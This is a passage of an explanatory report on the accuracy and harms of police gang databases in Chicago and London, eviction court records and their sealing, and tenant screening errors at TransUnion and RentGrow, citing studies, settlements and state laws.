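Chicago's police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, called gang information "a vital part of CPD's anti-violence efforts". He promised a replacement, the Criminal Enterprise Database, with stricter standards, regular audits and an appeals process, but the old records would remain. He rejected the inspector general's call for a public evaluation of whether the data helped reduce violence, so the department's main argument for keeping the records remained untested.

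By 2021 the department had made little progress on the replacement and had still not explained how useful the information was to it. In September 2023 the city's civilian police commission voted to end the gang database. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Recent Developments on Chicago Police Department's Use of Gang Data* (2023), published that November, describes the arrest cards in the past tense.

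### Scores and colours in London

London's Metropolitan Police began using the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after riots the year before. Unlike CalGang, it gave each listed person a risk score, but people decided whom to list. Officers in each borough could add someone they had identified as a gang member if reliable intelligence from more than one source corroborated this. The intelligence could come from police, partner agencies or the community, and did not have to include a conviction.

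The score then counted evidence of violence and weapons offences, and intelligence about access to weapons and involvement in gang violence. Drug offences earned no points, according to MOPAC's *Gangs Matrix Review* (2018), an assessment by the mayor's office for policing. The police also scored people as victims, to identify those who needed protection. Each person was placed in a red, amber or green band, with red for the greatest risk.

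Most people on the Matrix were in the green band, the lowest. In October 2021 it held 2,012 people, of whom 65 percent were green, 29 percent amber and 5.6 percent red, according to MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022). The 2018 review had found a substantial number of people with a harm score of zero. They may still have belonged to gangs, but the police had justified the Matrix as a tool against violence, and a score of zero meant that its formula had counted no violence for them. The automated score could therefore have helped to correct the human decision to list someone. The Mayor of London recommended re-examining everyone in the green band and removing those who did not meet strict criteria.

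### Sharing the Matrix with landlords and schools

In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ordered the police to change how they ran the Matrix. The ICO accepted that a database could serve a valid purpose, but found serious breaches of data protection law. Local Government Lawyer reports that boroughs applied the rules inconsistently and that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix, so police continued to monitor them even when intelligence showed they were no longer active gang members.

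The police also shared data in bulk with other organisations, without separating high-risk people from low-risk ones and sometimes without an agreement on how the recipients could use it. Amnesty International UK, a human rights group that had investigated the Matrix, named housing associations and schools among the recipients. The police said sharing let these partners offer mentoring, education or a new home away from a gang. But the same information could lead a landlord to see a tenant as a threat. *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office, quotes the office's former head warning about damage to people's chances of housing or work.

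These harms did not necessarily depend on the score. Police could use it to decide whom to pursue first, but a green rating would not protect someone if a housing association treated everyone on a shared list as dangerous. The ICO described potential damage and distress, particularly to young Black men, which is weaker evidence than a documented case of someone losing a home because of the Matrix.

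Correcting false entries would have helped only some of the people at risk. The man in the Sonoma garage needed the police to delete his record. A London stabbing victim's record might have been accurate, but the police needed to mark it clearly as a victim's before sharing it. A former gang member who had committed violence years earlier needed the entry removed on time, with no informal copies left. Someone still in a gang could lose a tenancy because of a true entry, and the dispute then is whether a landlord should have that information.

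### Did listing people reduce violence?

The police had a serious reason to focus on gangs. In 2021 they linked gangs to 81 percent of the London shootings in which someone was hit, although that share depends partly on how officers classify a shooting. In MOPAC's statistical model, the strongest predictors of inclusion on the list were features of a person's criminal history, such as robbery, repeat offending and more harmful crimes. Age and sex also predicted inclusion, and ethnicity was a smaller but significant predictor.

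This counters the suggestion that officers picked names purely by race, but it doesn't fully explain why 80 percent of the people on the Matrix were Black. MOPAC found that Black males were over-represented even compared with the people police recorded as violent offenders or victims. The gap was smaller for the most serious offences. Black males made up about 74 percent of suspects and victims in cases involving a threat to life, though there were few such cases.

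The Metropolitan Police based their main claim of success on 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix. These people received more and more convictions, cautions and warnings before police added them to the Matrix, and far fewer afterwards. The numbers kept falling, but more slowly, after police removed them from it. Violent offences followed the same pattern, and they were also victims of crime less often. The police inferred that the Matrix "saves lives".

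The same pattern could appear through regression to the mean, even if the Matrix had no effect. Suppose that 1,000 young men each have a 20 percent chance of a conviction in any year, and that police list the 200 who are convicted this year. About 40 of those 200 will be convicted again next year. The share with a conviction falls from 100 percent to 20 percent, although nobody's behaviour has changed, because police listed the men just after a year in which all of them were convicted.

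Prison and age could also explain part of the fall. In December 2021, 37 percent of the people on the Matrix were in custody. Others may have grown out of offending. MOPAC accepted that the Matrix had a positive effect but said it couldn't identify the reasons because partner agencies had supplied too little data. Without a comparison group of similar people whom police did not list, like the one RAND used in Chicago, the figures can't show how much of the fall was due to the Matrix.

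Even a real fall in offending wouldn't show that the scores predicted anything, since police attention or offers of help might work equally well for people chosen another way. To test the scores, researchers would need to follow people in each band and see whether those in red later committed or suffered more violence than those in green. They would also need to check whether the score predicted violence better than a count of past violent offences. MOPAC's model doesn't test this, because it predicts who gets listed, not who becomes violent.

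### The end of the Matrix and what replaced it

After the ICO's order, the police removed 374 people from the Matrix, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. By December 2021 it listed 1,933 people, about half its 2017 peak. In October 2022 the police promised to redesign it completely, and the following month they settled a legal challenge from the human rights group Liberty, accepting that they had operated the Matrix unlawfully.

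The Metropolitan Police stopped using the Gangs Violence Matrix on 13 February 2024. They planned to keep the data for one more year so that people could ask what was recorded about them, and then destroy it. Destroying it would stop old labels from circulating but would also make it impossible to test the scores against later violence.

Police Professional's *MPS to decommission Gangs Violence Matrix* reports that police in each area will use the replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, to direct resources towards the people who cause the most harm. Focusing on violence could reduce the need to decide who belongs to a gang, but someone will still need to check any police intelligence the assessment relies on.

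Other British forces have faced similar criticism. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty objected in a February 2025 report that Greater Manchester Police's XCalibre database had profiled people on the "perception" of gang involvement, without evidence that they had committed offences. In June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on AI risk profiling in policing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*. Such a ban could cover a scoring system like the Matrix but would not affect officers who look up names in CalGang and trust the entries.

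## Eviction court records and the effect of sealing them

Eviction records are more reliable than police records of gang membership, because court filings prove that a landlord sued a tenant. But eviction records are less reliable about how the case ended and which person with a given name was sued than about the filing itself.

### Errors in 12 states

In *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021), Porton, Gromis and Desmond made the first systematic comparison of these errors across jurisdictions. They collected more than 3.6 million court records from 12 states and looked for four problems. The table follows the definitions in the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020).

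| Problem | What the researchers looked for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved case | No outcome on record | A tenant who paid and stayed may look like one who lost |
| Opaque case | An outcome too unclear to interpret | A reader has to guess who won |
| Duplicate case | The same case listed more than once | One lawsuit looks like several |
| Serial case | Several filings against one person at the same property | A tenant who never had to leave looks like someone evicted repeatedly |

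On average, 22 percent of the eviction records had an ambiguous outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history. The share ranged from 7.4 percent in Connecticut to 46.6 percent in South Carolina, a range HUD cites.

Unlike duplicates, serial cases are separate lawsuits. If a landlord sues a tenant in March, May and August, a file that lists three cases is correct, and it misleads only readers who assume that each case ended in an eviction. Serial cases made up 43 percent of the records in South Carolina, 36 percent in Virginia and 31 percent in Pennsylvania, but only 4 percent in Hawaii. South Carolina's high figure is therefore mostly due to landlords suing the same household repeatedly, and clerks' mistakes explain little of it.

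Repeated filings against the same household also inflate eviction rates. When Porton and colleagues adjusted for false and ambiguous records, state eviction rates fell by 14 percent on average. South Carolina's fell from 21.3 percent of renter households to 11.5 percent, probably in large part because a household sued three times was no longer counted as three households. Both counts are useful, because the number of cases measures the burden on courts and the number of households measures the burden on renters (Gromis, Fellows and colleagues, *Estimating Eviction Prevalence across the United States*, 2022).

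Error rates varied more by state than by any other feature the researchers examined, although cases with several tenants or with lawyers were also more likely to contain errors. The records from four states contained no unresolved cases. Courts there may formally close every case, or they may delete unresolved cases or withhold them from outsiders, so the absence of such cases doesn't prove that clerks made no mistakes.

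All four tests look for problems only within the records. If a clerk enters a judgment for the landlord in a case that the tenant won, the record passes. A case against the wrong person, or one based on a landlord's untrue claim, also passes. To find these errors, researchers would have to compare the database with the papers in the courthouse, as California's auditors did with CalGang, or ask the tenants. The 22 percent figure is too high as an estimate of clerical error because it includes real repeat lawsuits, but it also omits an unknown number of mistakes that look like ordinary entries.

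### How court files go wrong

Each step after the landlord files must be entered in the record separately. If the tenant doesn't respond, the court usually gives the landlord a default judgment. If the tenant does respond, the case may end in a dismissal, a settlement or a trial. If a clerk never enters the outcome, the record still shows that the landlord sued but not how the case ended.

Even a correct judgment may not mean that the tenant left because of it. Gromis and colleagues explain that the landlord and tenant can agree afterwards that the tenant will stay, and that a court can enter a default judgment against someone who moved out before the hearing. Most courts don't track whether the landlord obtained a writ, the order that lets a sheriff remove the tenant, and those that do may not update the entry if the landlord cancels it. *The “Scarlet E”* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025)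 cites research showing that in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, about two-thirds of filings between 2000 and 2016 led to an eviction order, but only about a quarter led to an eviction by the sheriff. Some of the other tenants will have left before the sheriff came.

A typical court file contains the names of the landlord and tenant, an address, the filing date, and any judgment with its date and amount. Gromis and colleagues did not find dates of birth or Social Security numbers in most files, so the address is the main way to tell apart two people with the same name. But courts record addresses inconsistently. One home near a city boundary may appear under Henrico in one case and Richmond in another, and apartment 2B at 123 Main Street can appear as "1232B Main Street". The researchers had to correct such entries before they could tell whether two cases concerned the same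 household. Screening companies face the same problem. Some courts still keep paper files, and data companies can introduce more errors when they copy these by hand.

Landlords add to the number of records by using the court to collect rent. Some sue with no intention of removing the tenant, according to the law review article *Dismantling the “Scarlet E”* (Benfer, 2026). In Cook County, Liao and colleagues found that cases filed in the first week of a month were more likely to come from landlords who file in bulk. They suggest that large landlords may sue automatically when tenants haven't yet paid that month's rent. If they do, a tenant whose wages always arrive a week after the rent is due could collect several eviction cases in a year without losing the apartment.

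One filing can also create records for several people. Benfer notes that landlords often name every occupant, including children and young adults who never signed the lease. About 7.6 million people a year live in households that receive at least one filing, and 40 percent of them are children.

### Wrong records and weak cases

Randy Dillard Sr., whose family's story Benfer (2026) tells in *The Scarlet E*, rented an apartment in the Bronx with a housing voucher. The roof leaked, mould made his son ill, and when the ceiling collapsed the city's housing authority stopped paying the rent. The landlord filed for eviction instead of making repairs. Landlords then routinely rejected Dillard's applications. Years later his son, Randy Dillard Jr., applied for his first apartment, and every landlord turned him down too. Benfer attributes the son's rejections to automated name-matching.

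The son had a wrong record, which a check of his date of birth could have removed. The father's record was accurate because his landlord had sued him, so checking it against the courthouse file would not have helped. He could instead object to the weight landlords gave to a lawsuit that followed a collapsed ceiling.

A dismissed eviction case usually stays public (Network for Public Health Law, *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records*, 2025), and it can count against the tenant in several ways. A screening report may leave out the dismissal. Even if the report includes it, the software that scores tenants may treat all filings alike. Benfer describes companies that count any contact with eviction court against a tenant, including cases that tenants themselves brought over housing conditions. A landlord with ten applicants can also pick one who has never been to court, without believing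 that the tenant whose case was dismissed did anything wrong.

Landlords have some reason to look at dismissed cases. A court may dismiss a case because the tenant has moved out, or because the landlord has received the late rent and stopped pursuing the lawsuit. Neither means that the tenant always paid on time. Liao and colleagues note that their research doesn't address how well an eviction record predicts unpaid rent.

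In Cook County, 39 percent of eviction filings between 2014 and 2017 did not end in an eviction, according to a report cited by NPR Illinois. That doesn't fit Upturn's claim that the "vast majority" of evictions don't end in a judgment for the landlord. Still, a landlord who rejects everyone with a filing will reject all the tenants in that 39 percent.

Some companies distinguish between filings and judgments. The American Apartment Owners Association, which sells tenant screening, says its database shows only cases from the past seven years that ended in a judgment. A spokeswoman told The Indiana Lawyer, for *Landlords cry foul as more states seal eviction records*, that a case the tenant won or settled out of court would not appear. A company can therefore keep many weak cases out of its reports without a change in the law, if the courts record outcomes correctly.

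### Who has a record

Renters of colour face eviction filings at an average rate of 6.2 percent and eviction judgments at 3.4 percent, compared with 3.4 and 2 percent for white renters, according to research that Benfer cites. Black women with children are at particular risk. Benfer also reports that Black people make up 18.6 percent of renters but account for more than half of all filings, which would put their filing rate at more than four times that of other renters. These figures, which come from different studies, show the direction of the gap but leave its size uncertain.

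Most of the gap arises when landlords decide to sue, according to the first set of figures. About 55 of every 100 filings against renters of colour end in a judgment, compared with about 59 of every 100 against white renters. Sealing every case that ended without a judgment would help many people of colour, but it would reduce the ratio between the two groups' eviction records only from 1.8 to 1.7. The figures can't separate differences in tenants' ability to pay from differences in how quickly landlords sue them.

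About 85 percent of landlords check applicants' eviction history. Benfer writes that a record typically leads to a rejection or a higher deposit, and that landlords read any past case as a sign that an applicant won't be a good tenant. Housing authorities also run background checks, so a record can affect an application for public housing or a voucher.

This evidence comes largely from surveys, interviews and court cases. It shows how landlords treat eviction records, but not how many applicants would have got the apartment if they had no record, since people with eviction records often also have poor credit. Health studies have the same weakness. Benfer reports that an eviction filing is associated with a 19 percent increase in early mortality, but the problems that led to the filing could account for much of that. To isolate the effect of the public record, researchers need to study tenants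 whose landlords sued them but whose cases were not public.

### Why the timing of sealing matters

Porton and colleagues suggest that courts use standard codes for outcomes, audit their files for repeated cases, and withhold unresolved cases from screening companies. These measures would help tenants whose files show no outcome but would do little for those whose files correctly show a dismissal. Many states have turned to sealing records to help this second group.

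| When the court closes the record | Example | What the tenant must do | What companies can copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At filing | California closes new cases for 60 days and opens them if the landlord wins | Nothing | Only cases that become public later |
| After a case ends without a win for the landlord | Maryland closes nonpayment cases within 60 days | Nothing | The case while it is pending, and its outcome |
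| After a fixed time | Washington, D.C., closes cases that landlords won after three years | Nothing | The whole case, for years |
| On request | Rhode Island closes a dismissed case if the tenant files a motion | Know about the record and apply | The whole case until the court grants the motion |
| At a judge's discretion | Illinois allows sealing in the interests of justice | Apply and persuade the judge | The whole case until the judge agrees |

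Sealing a court record doesn't erase the copies that companies already hold. If a company downloads new cases every night, sealing a case when it is dismissed two months after filing is too late to keep it private. Benfer points out that many laws delay sealing by 30 to 60 days, partly to allow appeals, and that companies can collect the file during that time. For this reason, Upturn's *How to Seal Eviction Records* (2022) recommends sealing cases automatically at filing.

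Sealing on request adds another obstacle, because tenants have to know that they can ask. Many don't realise that going to housing court creates a lasting public record, and few apply without legal help. *Removing housing barriers through record relief*, from the National Center for State Courts, describes standard forms in plain language that courts can use to make applying easier.

Where judges have discretion over sealing, tenants may have to prove harm before it happens. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Washington State overturned an order hiding the names of tenants who had met their obligations and settled with their landlord. The tenants had housing at the time, and only one landlord had rejected them. The court called their fear of future rejections speculative and suggested that they seek a change in the law. By the time such tenants can show repeated rejections, screening companies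 will long since have obtained their court records.

Some states try to limit copying or reporting instead. Maine makes certain eviction records available only at the courthouse, which prevents automated downloads. Connecticut removes dismissed and withdrawn cases from its website within 30 days and bars the sale of the removed records for commercial purposes. Judges in Washington State can now order "limited dissemination", which leaves the file public but forbids screening companies to report the case or use it in a score. Such a rule can cover copies a company already holds, but it works only if someone enforces it.

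### State laws in 2026

Twenty states and Washington, D.C., had adopted sealing laws by September 2025, and 18 of those laws were in force. Benfer counted more than twenty states with such laws by July 2026, but only California and Colorado protected tenants as soon as a case began. *2026 State Legislative Trends in the South* (Hussein, 2026) lists eviction record sealing among that year's themes in southern legislatures.

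Sealing rules differ greatly even for dismissed cases. Nevada seals them after ten court days, Utah requires at least 120 days from the filing, and Idaho requires three years. Massachusetts began letting tenants apply for sealing in May 2025, and Quattrochi, who heads a landlords' association there, says that nearly all eviction cases can qualify under the right circumstances. In Ohio the rules vary by court, and Cleveland, Dayton and Toledo have their own. *The Art of the Seal* (Ross, 2025) compares the laws of California, Nevada and Utah and argues that Ohio should adopt a statewide law.

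Judges can resist sealing laws, as they did in Minnesota. In 2023 the legislature passed a law, quoted in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Order Regarding Minn. Stat. § 504B.321, Subd. 6*, that would have closed eviction files to the public until final judgment. That August, before the law took effect, the court ordered that eviction records would stay public unless court rules or a court order provided otherwise, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

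The legislature also required courts to expunge a case, which removes it from public view, once a tenant had fulfilled the terms of a settlement. Sela Investments, a landlord, challenged this provision, and an appeals court struck it down for infringing on judges' authority over their own records, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch (2025). The Minnesota Supreme Court vacated that decision in June 2026 in *Sela Investments, Ltd LLP vs. J.H* (2026). Sela lacked standing because it had not shown that the law harmed or threatened its legal interests, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The ruling left the constitutional question open. In February 2026 the appeals court had also struck down a provision requiring expungement after three years, again for violating the separation of powers.

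Sealing court records can make it harder for the public to see how judges treat tenants and which landlords sue most often. Porton and colleagues could not have counted serial cases without open records. Sealing laws can include exceptions for such uses. Massachusetts permits the release of sealed data for research and journalism after removing people's identities, and a similar exception in Illinois made the best study of sealing possible.

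### The Cook County study

In May 2021 Illinois passed a temporary law to protect renters during the pandemic. Until 31 March 2022, courts had to seal each new residential eviction case at filing. They also had to seal cases filed since 9 March 2020, some of which had been public for 14 months. From 1 April 2022, new cases were public by default again.

Liao and colleagues obtained both the sealed and the public files from Cook County's court. They searched for each case number in a database from Record Information Services, a company that compiles Illinois court records. The database contained more than 96 percent of the cases sealed retroactively, but only 0.4 percent of those filed under seal between December 2021 and March 2022. It contained about 68 percent of new cases filed after the law expired.

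This is strong evidence that timing matters, because the same state law applied to both groups of sealed cases and only the method differed. But it covers only the records one company held, which may differ from what landlords read, because a company could store a sealed case and leave it out of its reports. Some companies did include sealed cases in their reports, as the next section describes.

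The researchers then asked whether sealing had helped tenants. They compared people whose landlords sued in the last four months of sealing with people whose landlords sued in the following four months, when records were public. Address histories from a consumer data company showed who moved. They could match only about a quarter of the tenants to these histories, which left 1,813 sued during sealing and 2,331 sued after it ended.

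They also measured "doubling up", or moving in with others because of hardship. They counted a tenant as doubled up after a move into a home where someone had lived for at least six months before the move and stayed for at least six months after it. This measure includes tenants who moved in with a partner by choice as well as those who moved because of hardship.

The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before their landlords sued. Afterwards, people whose cases fell in the public period moved and doubled up more often. But the sealed cases came from winter and early spring, while the public cases came from April to July. Tenants sued in spring may find it easier to move because more leases end in summer and they may have received a tax refund. To remove this seasonal difference, the researchers measured the same gap among tenants sued between 2016 and 2018, when no sealing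 law applied. The last column gives rough 95 percent ranges, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Within a year of filing | Tenants with sealed-period cases | Increase for public-period cases | Increase after adjusting for season | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least once | 29.0% | 5.5 points | 2.2 points | −1.1 to 5.5 |
| Moved to another zip code | 23.8% | 5.7 points | 3.1 points | −0.2 to 6.4 |
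| Doubled up | 18.8% | 3.1 points | 1.3 points | −1.8 to 4.4 |

The paper's summary relies on the unadjusted increases, which are statistically significant. After adjustment, the increases in moving and doubling up are less than half as large, and neither is significant. The adjusted increase in moves to another zip code was significant at six months but only borderline after a year. Liao and colleagues argue that seasons don't explain the whole effect, especially early on. They may be right, but the adjusted figures are also compatible with no effect. After two years, the adjusted difference in the share who had moved was 0.3 percentage points.

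These estimates compare two periods, and about a third of the cases from the period when records were public never reached the database. The effect on a tenant whose record was visible could therefore be about 50% larger. The results were similar for tenants with and without an eviction order, so differences in how the cases ended probably don't explain them.

Public eviction records had no measurable effect on the use of homeless services in Chicago. Nearly two years after filing, 2.4 percent of tenants whose cases were filed while records were sealed had entered a shelter, and the estimated increase for those with public records was 0.2 percentage points. The researchers call this a precise null result, but the range of uncertainty includes an increase of about 0.8 points, which would be a third more shelter entries. The credit results are inconclusive because their range of uncertainty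 includes a 70 percent increase in debts sent to collection.

Surprisingly, people with cases from the public period lived in slightly less poor neighbourhoods a year later, with a poverty rate 0.6 percentage points lower. The difference seemed to come from people who had doubled up. A tenant who moves in with a relative can end up in a better area but without a lease of their own.

The effects may be small because an eviction record is seldom a tenant's only problem. Credit scores tend to drop before the landlord sues, and many low-income tenants have older eviction cases that the Illinois law did not seal. A landlord who can't see the latest case may still reject the applicant for other reasons. Tenants with good credit and a single dismissed case might benefit much more, but the study has no separate results for them.

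Benfer writes that research shows that sealing a record earlier does more for housing stability. The Cook County study supports part of that argument, since early sealing kept cases out of the database. But it compared the later housing of tenants with sealed cases and tenants with public cases, and did not compare tenants whose cases were sealed early with those whose cases were sealed late.

### How landlords might respond

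Landlords who can no longer see eviction records could raise rents or deposits to cover the added risk, or demand higher incomes and better credit. They could also judge applicants by the groups they belong to, which economists call statistical discrimination.

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group have an eviction record, and 10 of 100 from another. A landlord who sees the records can reject those 30 people and consider the other 170. If the records are sealed, the landlord may guess that anyone from the first group is twice as likely to have been sued, and favour the second. That would be illegal but hard to prove, and it would hurt the 80 people in the first group who have no record. Liao and colleagues point to a similar debate about "ban the box" laws, which limit what employers can ask about criminal history. Some studies found that employers discriminated more against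 Black and Hispanic men after these laws took effect.

The closest test in housing comes from Minneapolis, which in June 2020 began restricting how landlords could screen applicants. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening*, the main limits covered credit scores, misdemeanours older than three years, felonies older than seven, and evictions older than three. Landlords could instead assess each applicant individually.

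For six months before and six months after the change, Gorzig and Rho (2026), in *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, emailed landlords who had advertised apartments, posing as applicants with names associated with white, African American or Somali American people. Discrimination against African American and Somali American men increased after the change. It also increased relative to neighbouring St. Paul, which suggests a cause specific to Minneapolis. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Limiting Applicant Information on Rental Housing Discrimination*, reports that the increase was largest for men, for apartments with two or more bedrooms, and in historically Black neighbourhoods.

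This result makes the objection serious, but the experiment did not test sealing. Minneapolis restricted several kinds of information at once, and losing credit scores may have worried landlords more than losing old eviction cases. Landlords could still consider recent eviction judgments. The experiment measured how landlords responded to a first email, not who got the apartment or what rent they paid. The second six months followed the police killing of George Floyd and the unrest in Minneapolis, which may have affected landlords in the two cities differently.

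The Cook County study can't show whether sealing leads landlords to change their rents or screening rules because, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, landlords had little reason to change them in response to a temporary law. Permanent sealing in California and Colorado would provide a better test. Researchers could send similar emails before and after such a law takes effect, in that state and a neighbouring one, and record the rents and deposits that landlords ask for. They would also need to follow applicants with no eviction record, because they are the people statistical discrimination would harm.

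## Errors in TransUnion and RentGrow tenant reports

A tenant who wins in court, and even gets the case sealed, can still lose an apartment because of a screening company's report. In October 2023 the FTC and CFPB sued TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, and its subsidiary TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions. The subsidiary sold hundreds of thousands of reports containing eviction records every year, and the agencies alleged that many of these reports misstated court records. TransUnion settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

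### What happened to eviction cases in TransUnion's reports

The table shows how each alleged fault could change the way a report describes a single dismissed case in which the landlord had claimed $1,500. The $1,500 figure is invented, but the faults and dates come from the complaint.

| Alleged fault | How the dismissed case could appear | When the company changed its practice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for one case | Two entries, often with other cases in between | April 2021, when it began grouping entries by case |
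| Outdated or wrong outcome | A filing with no outcome, or a judgment for the landlord | April 2020, when it took steps to reduce outdated outcomes |
| Wrong label | "Judgment Amount" of $1,500 | March 2019, when it renamed the field "Amount" in at least some reports |
| Sealed case kept | The filing, although the court had closed the file | November 2021 |
| Data vendor not named | The court as the only source | June 2021 |

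The company listed each event in a case as a separate entry. The filing was one entry, the judgment or dismissal was another, and a later note that the tenant had paid could be a third. A tenant with two cases could have four entries scattered through the report, and a landlord had to match them up to see that there were only two lawsuits. A dismissal should have helped the tenant, but it made the eviction history look longer. Even after April 2021, a case could still take up several entries, and some customers kept getting the old format.

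TransUnion bought its eviction records from LexisNexis under the "AS IS" contract described earlier, in which LexisNexis also warned that its own sources might be incomplete or inaccurate. The agencies alleged that TransUnion set no specific requirements for accuracy or completeness, and that until April 2020 it reported records regardless of when they were last updated. Some reports therefore showed only a filing, although the court had recorded the outcome months or years earlier.

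Other reports showed a judgment for the landlord in a case that the court had dismissed. An outdated copy of the court record could lack a dismissal, but it would show a judgment for the landlord only if the court had first ruled that way and later changed its decision. Otherwise, someone must have entered or converted the outcome incorrectly, and more frequent updates might not have fixed the error.

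The "Judgment Amount" field often held the amount the landlord claimed, even when the tenant had won the case. The field's new label, "Amount", was no longer false, but it was too vague to be much use because readers couldn't tell whether the figure was a landlord's claim, a court's award or the unpaid part of an award.

TransUnion relied on updates from LexisNexis to remove sealed cases. These updates flagged records that were missing from the public files, but they may have skipped cases more than a year old if the filing was the only event on record. TransUnion allegedly knew this by June 2018. This is worrying because many sealing laws protect tenants whose cases ended without a judgment. If LexisNexis had also missed the dismissal, such a case would look like a bare filing, and the updates could then miss that it had been sealed. In May 2021, Illinois sealed cases up to 14 months old,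 so the oldest were already old enough for the updates to skip.

The FCRA's duty of "maximum possible accuracy" applies to a company's procedures, so one wrong entry doesn't prove a violation. The agencies had to show that TransUnion's methods were at fault, which is why the dates of its changes matter. Three of the five changes in the table, those of April 2020, April 2021 and June 2021, came only after the FTC had formally demanded information. The agencies also said that tens of thousands of disputes about eviction records should have alerted the company. Even if all these disputes were justified, they concerned a small minority of its reports, but tenants who never saw their reports had no reason to dispute them.

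### The $15 million settlement

TransUnion agreed to pay $11 million in compensation and a $4 million penalty. The FTC called it the largest sum it had ever recovered in a tenant screening case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2023) sets out who could receive the compensation:

- people who had disputed the outcome, the judgment amount or the reporting of a sealed eviction case since December 2015, and whose dispute led to a change
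- people whom the company had recommended rejecting because of an eviction record since September 2016, if it had also linked them to an eviction record with no final outcome

Nobody had to prove that the error had cost them an apartment, which would have been very hard years later. But the definition leaves some people out. Tenants might get nothing if they never found out that their report had turned a dismissal into a judgment, or if their only problem was that one case looked like three. The payments were also unlikely to cover serious losses. If 50,000 people qualified and shared the money equally, each would get $220, enough for a few application fees but not for weeks in temporary housing.

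The changes to future reports may matter more. The order requires written procedures to keep out sealed cases, cases with no final outcome, repeated entries for one case, and any amount other than a final judgment or the balance left after payments. Porton and colleagues had proposed that courts withhold unresolved cases from screening companies, whereas the order requires the company to filter them out.

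However, TransUnion may still report a dismissed case, because a dismissal is a final outcome. The Baltimore tenant's new landlord should now see one entry, marked as a dismissal with no amount listed, but can still reject the application because of that entry.

TransUnion must also study disputes for common causes and correct those causes, either itself or with its data vendors. A committee must oversee this work and meet at least once a quarter. These duties apply only to TransUnion, so other companies can keep listing every event as a separate entry until someone sues them too.

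### RentGrow's duplicate records

The US Department of Justice sued RentGrow over similar practices in July 2026, after an FTC investigation. RentGrow resells other companies' records to thousands of property owners and managers. The government alleged that RentGrow's vendors often sent it clearly separated cases, but its own report layout did not keep them separate. In one report, three events from two eviction cases appeared as three records, although the vendor's data had grouped them correctly.

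The applicant with two records appeared to have six partly because the report used small type, lacked clear headings, and spread the same record over several pages. RentGrow also frequently listed a criminal conviction more than once when it appeared in both a county and a state database.

The report on the applicant with 15 criminal charges spread them over seven criminal records, several of which repeated one another. Merging the duplicates would have shortened the list but still left crimes that the applicant denied having any connection with. The removal of all 15 charges after the dispute shows that the rejection was based on records RentGrow could not defend. It doesn't prove that the charges belonged to somebody else, since companies also delete items they can't verify. The complaint does not specify whether the apartment was still available.

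The complaint doesn't explain how those charges got into the report, but it describes a weakness in how RentGrow checked its matches. RentGrow's vendors used past addresses and middle names from LexisNexis's Accurint database to find court records. RentGrow kept this data and checked disputed matches against it. If Accurint had merged the address histories of two women named Maria Garcia, the false address could attach one woman's eviction to the other, and the check after a dispute would find the same address and confirm the mistake. Because RentGrow allegedly did not disclose this source, the applicant would not know which data to challenge.

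RentGrow agreed to a $2.25 million penalty. The FTC says the proposed order requires the company to have procedures to prevent repeated entries and bars it from misleading applicants about whether it has sent landlords an updated report. The settlement needed a court's approval, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company* (2026). A federal court has since entered the order, according to GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations*. The FTC's web page on the case, *United States of America v. RentGrow, Inc*, still listed it as pending in August 2026, but the page may have been out of date.

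As in the TransUnion case, the settlement ended the lawsuit without a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The government asked for a penalty and a ban on the conduct, but not specifically for compensation for applicants. The law allows a penalty of up to $4,983 for each knowing violation, so $2.25 million is the maximum for only about 450 violations.

### Matching by name alone

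Most of the errors alleged in the TransUnion complaint would mislead a landlord even if the company had matched the records to the right person. Name-only matching can attach a stranger's record to an applicant who has never been to court. Neither complaint alleges this practice, but TransUnion had already lost a case over it. TransUnion had told a customer that an applicant's name matched one on a government sanctions list, although its own files showed that the alert concerned somebody else. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that comparing names alone did not satisfy the FCRA.

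A jury later found TransUnion liable for similar matching in a second case. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2021 over the question of who had the right to sue. CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) describes both cases.

Simple arithmetic shows why a name is such a weak identifier. Suppose that 2,000 other adults share an applicant's first and last name, and that 5 percent of them have one eviction record each. A company that searches everywhere by name will find 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 records belonging to other people. If it also requires the date of birth to match, most of them disappear:

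expected wrong records = people with the same name × share with a record ÷ number of possible birth dates

Adults born over a span of about 50 years have roughly 18,000 possible birth dates, so the expected number of wrong records per applicant falls to 100 ÷ 18,000, or about 0.006. About one applicant in 180 with a name this common would still get a stranger's record. The table also includes a looser rule, which accepts anyone born in the same year, and a much more common name.

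| Matching rule | Wrong records if 2,000 others share the name | Wrong records if 30,000 others share the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 100 | 1,500 |
| Name and year of birth | 2 | 30 |
| Name and full date of birth | 0.006 | 0.08 |

The second column of results is realistic for people with very common names. The CFPB cited a study that found several full names, such as James Smith, that are each shared by more than 30,000 people in the United States. Under these assumptions, about one James Smith in 12 would have a stranger's eviction on his report, even if the full date of birth had to match. The agency therefore said that a company may often need several identifiers besides the name.

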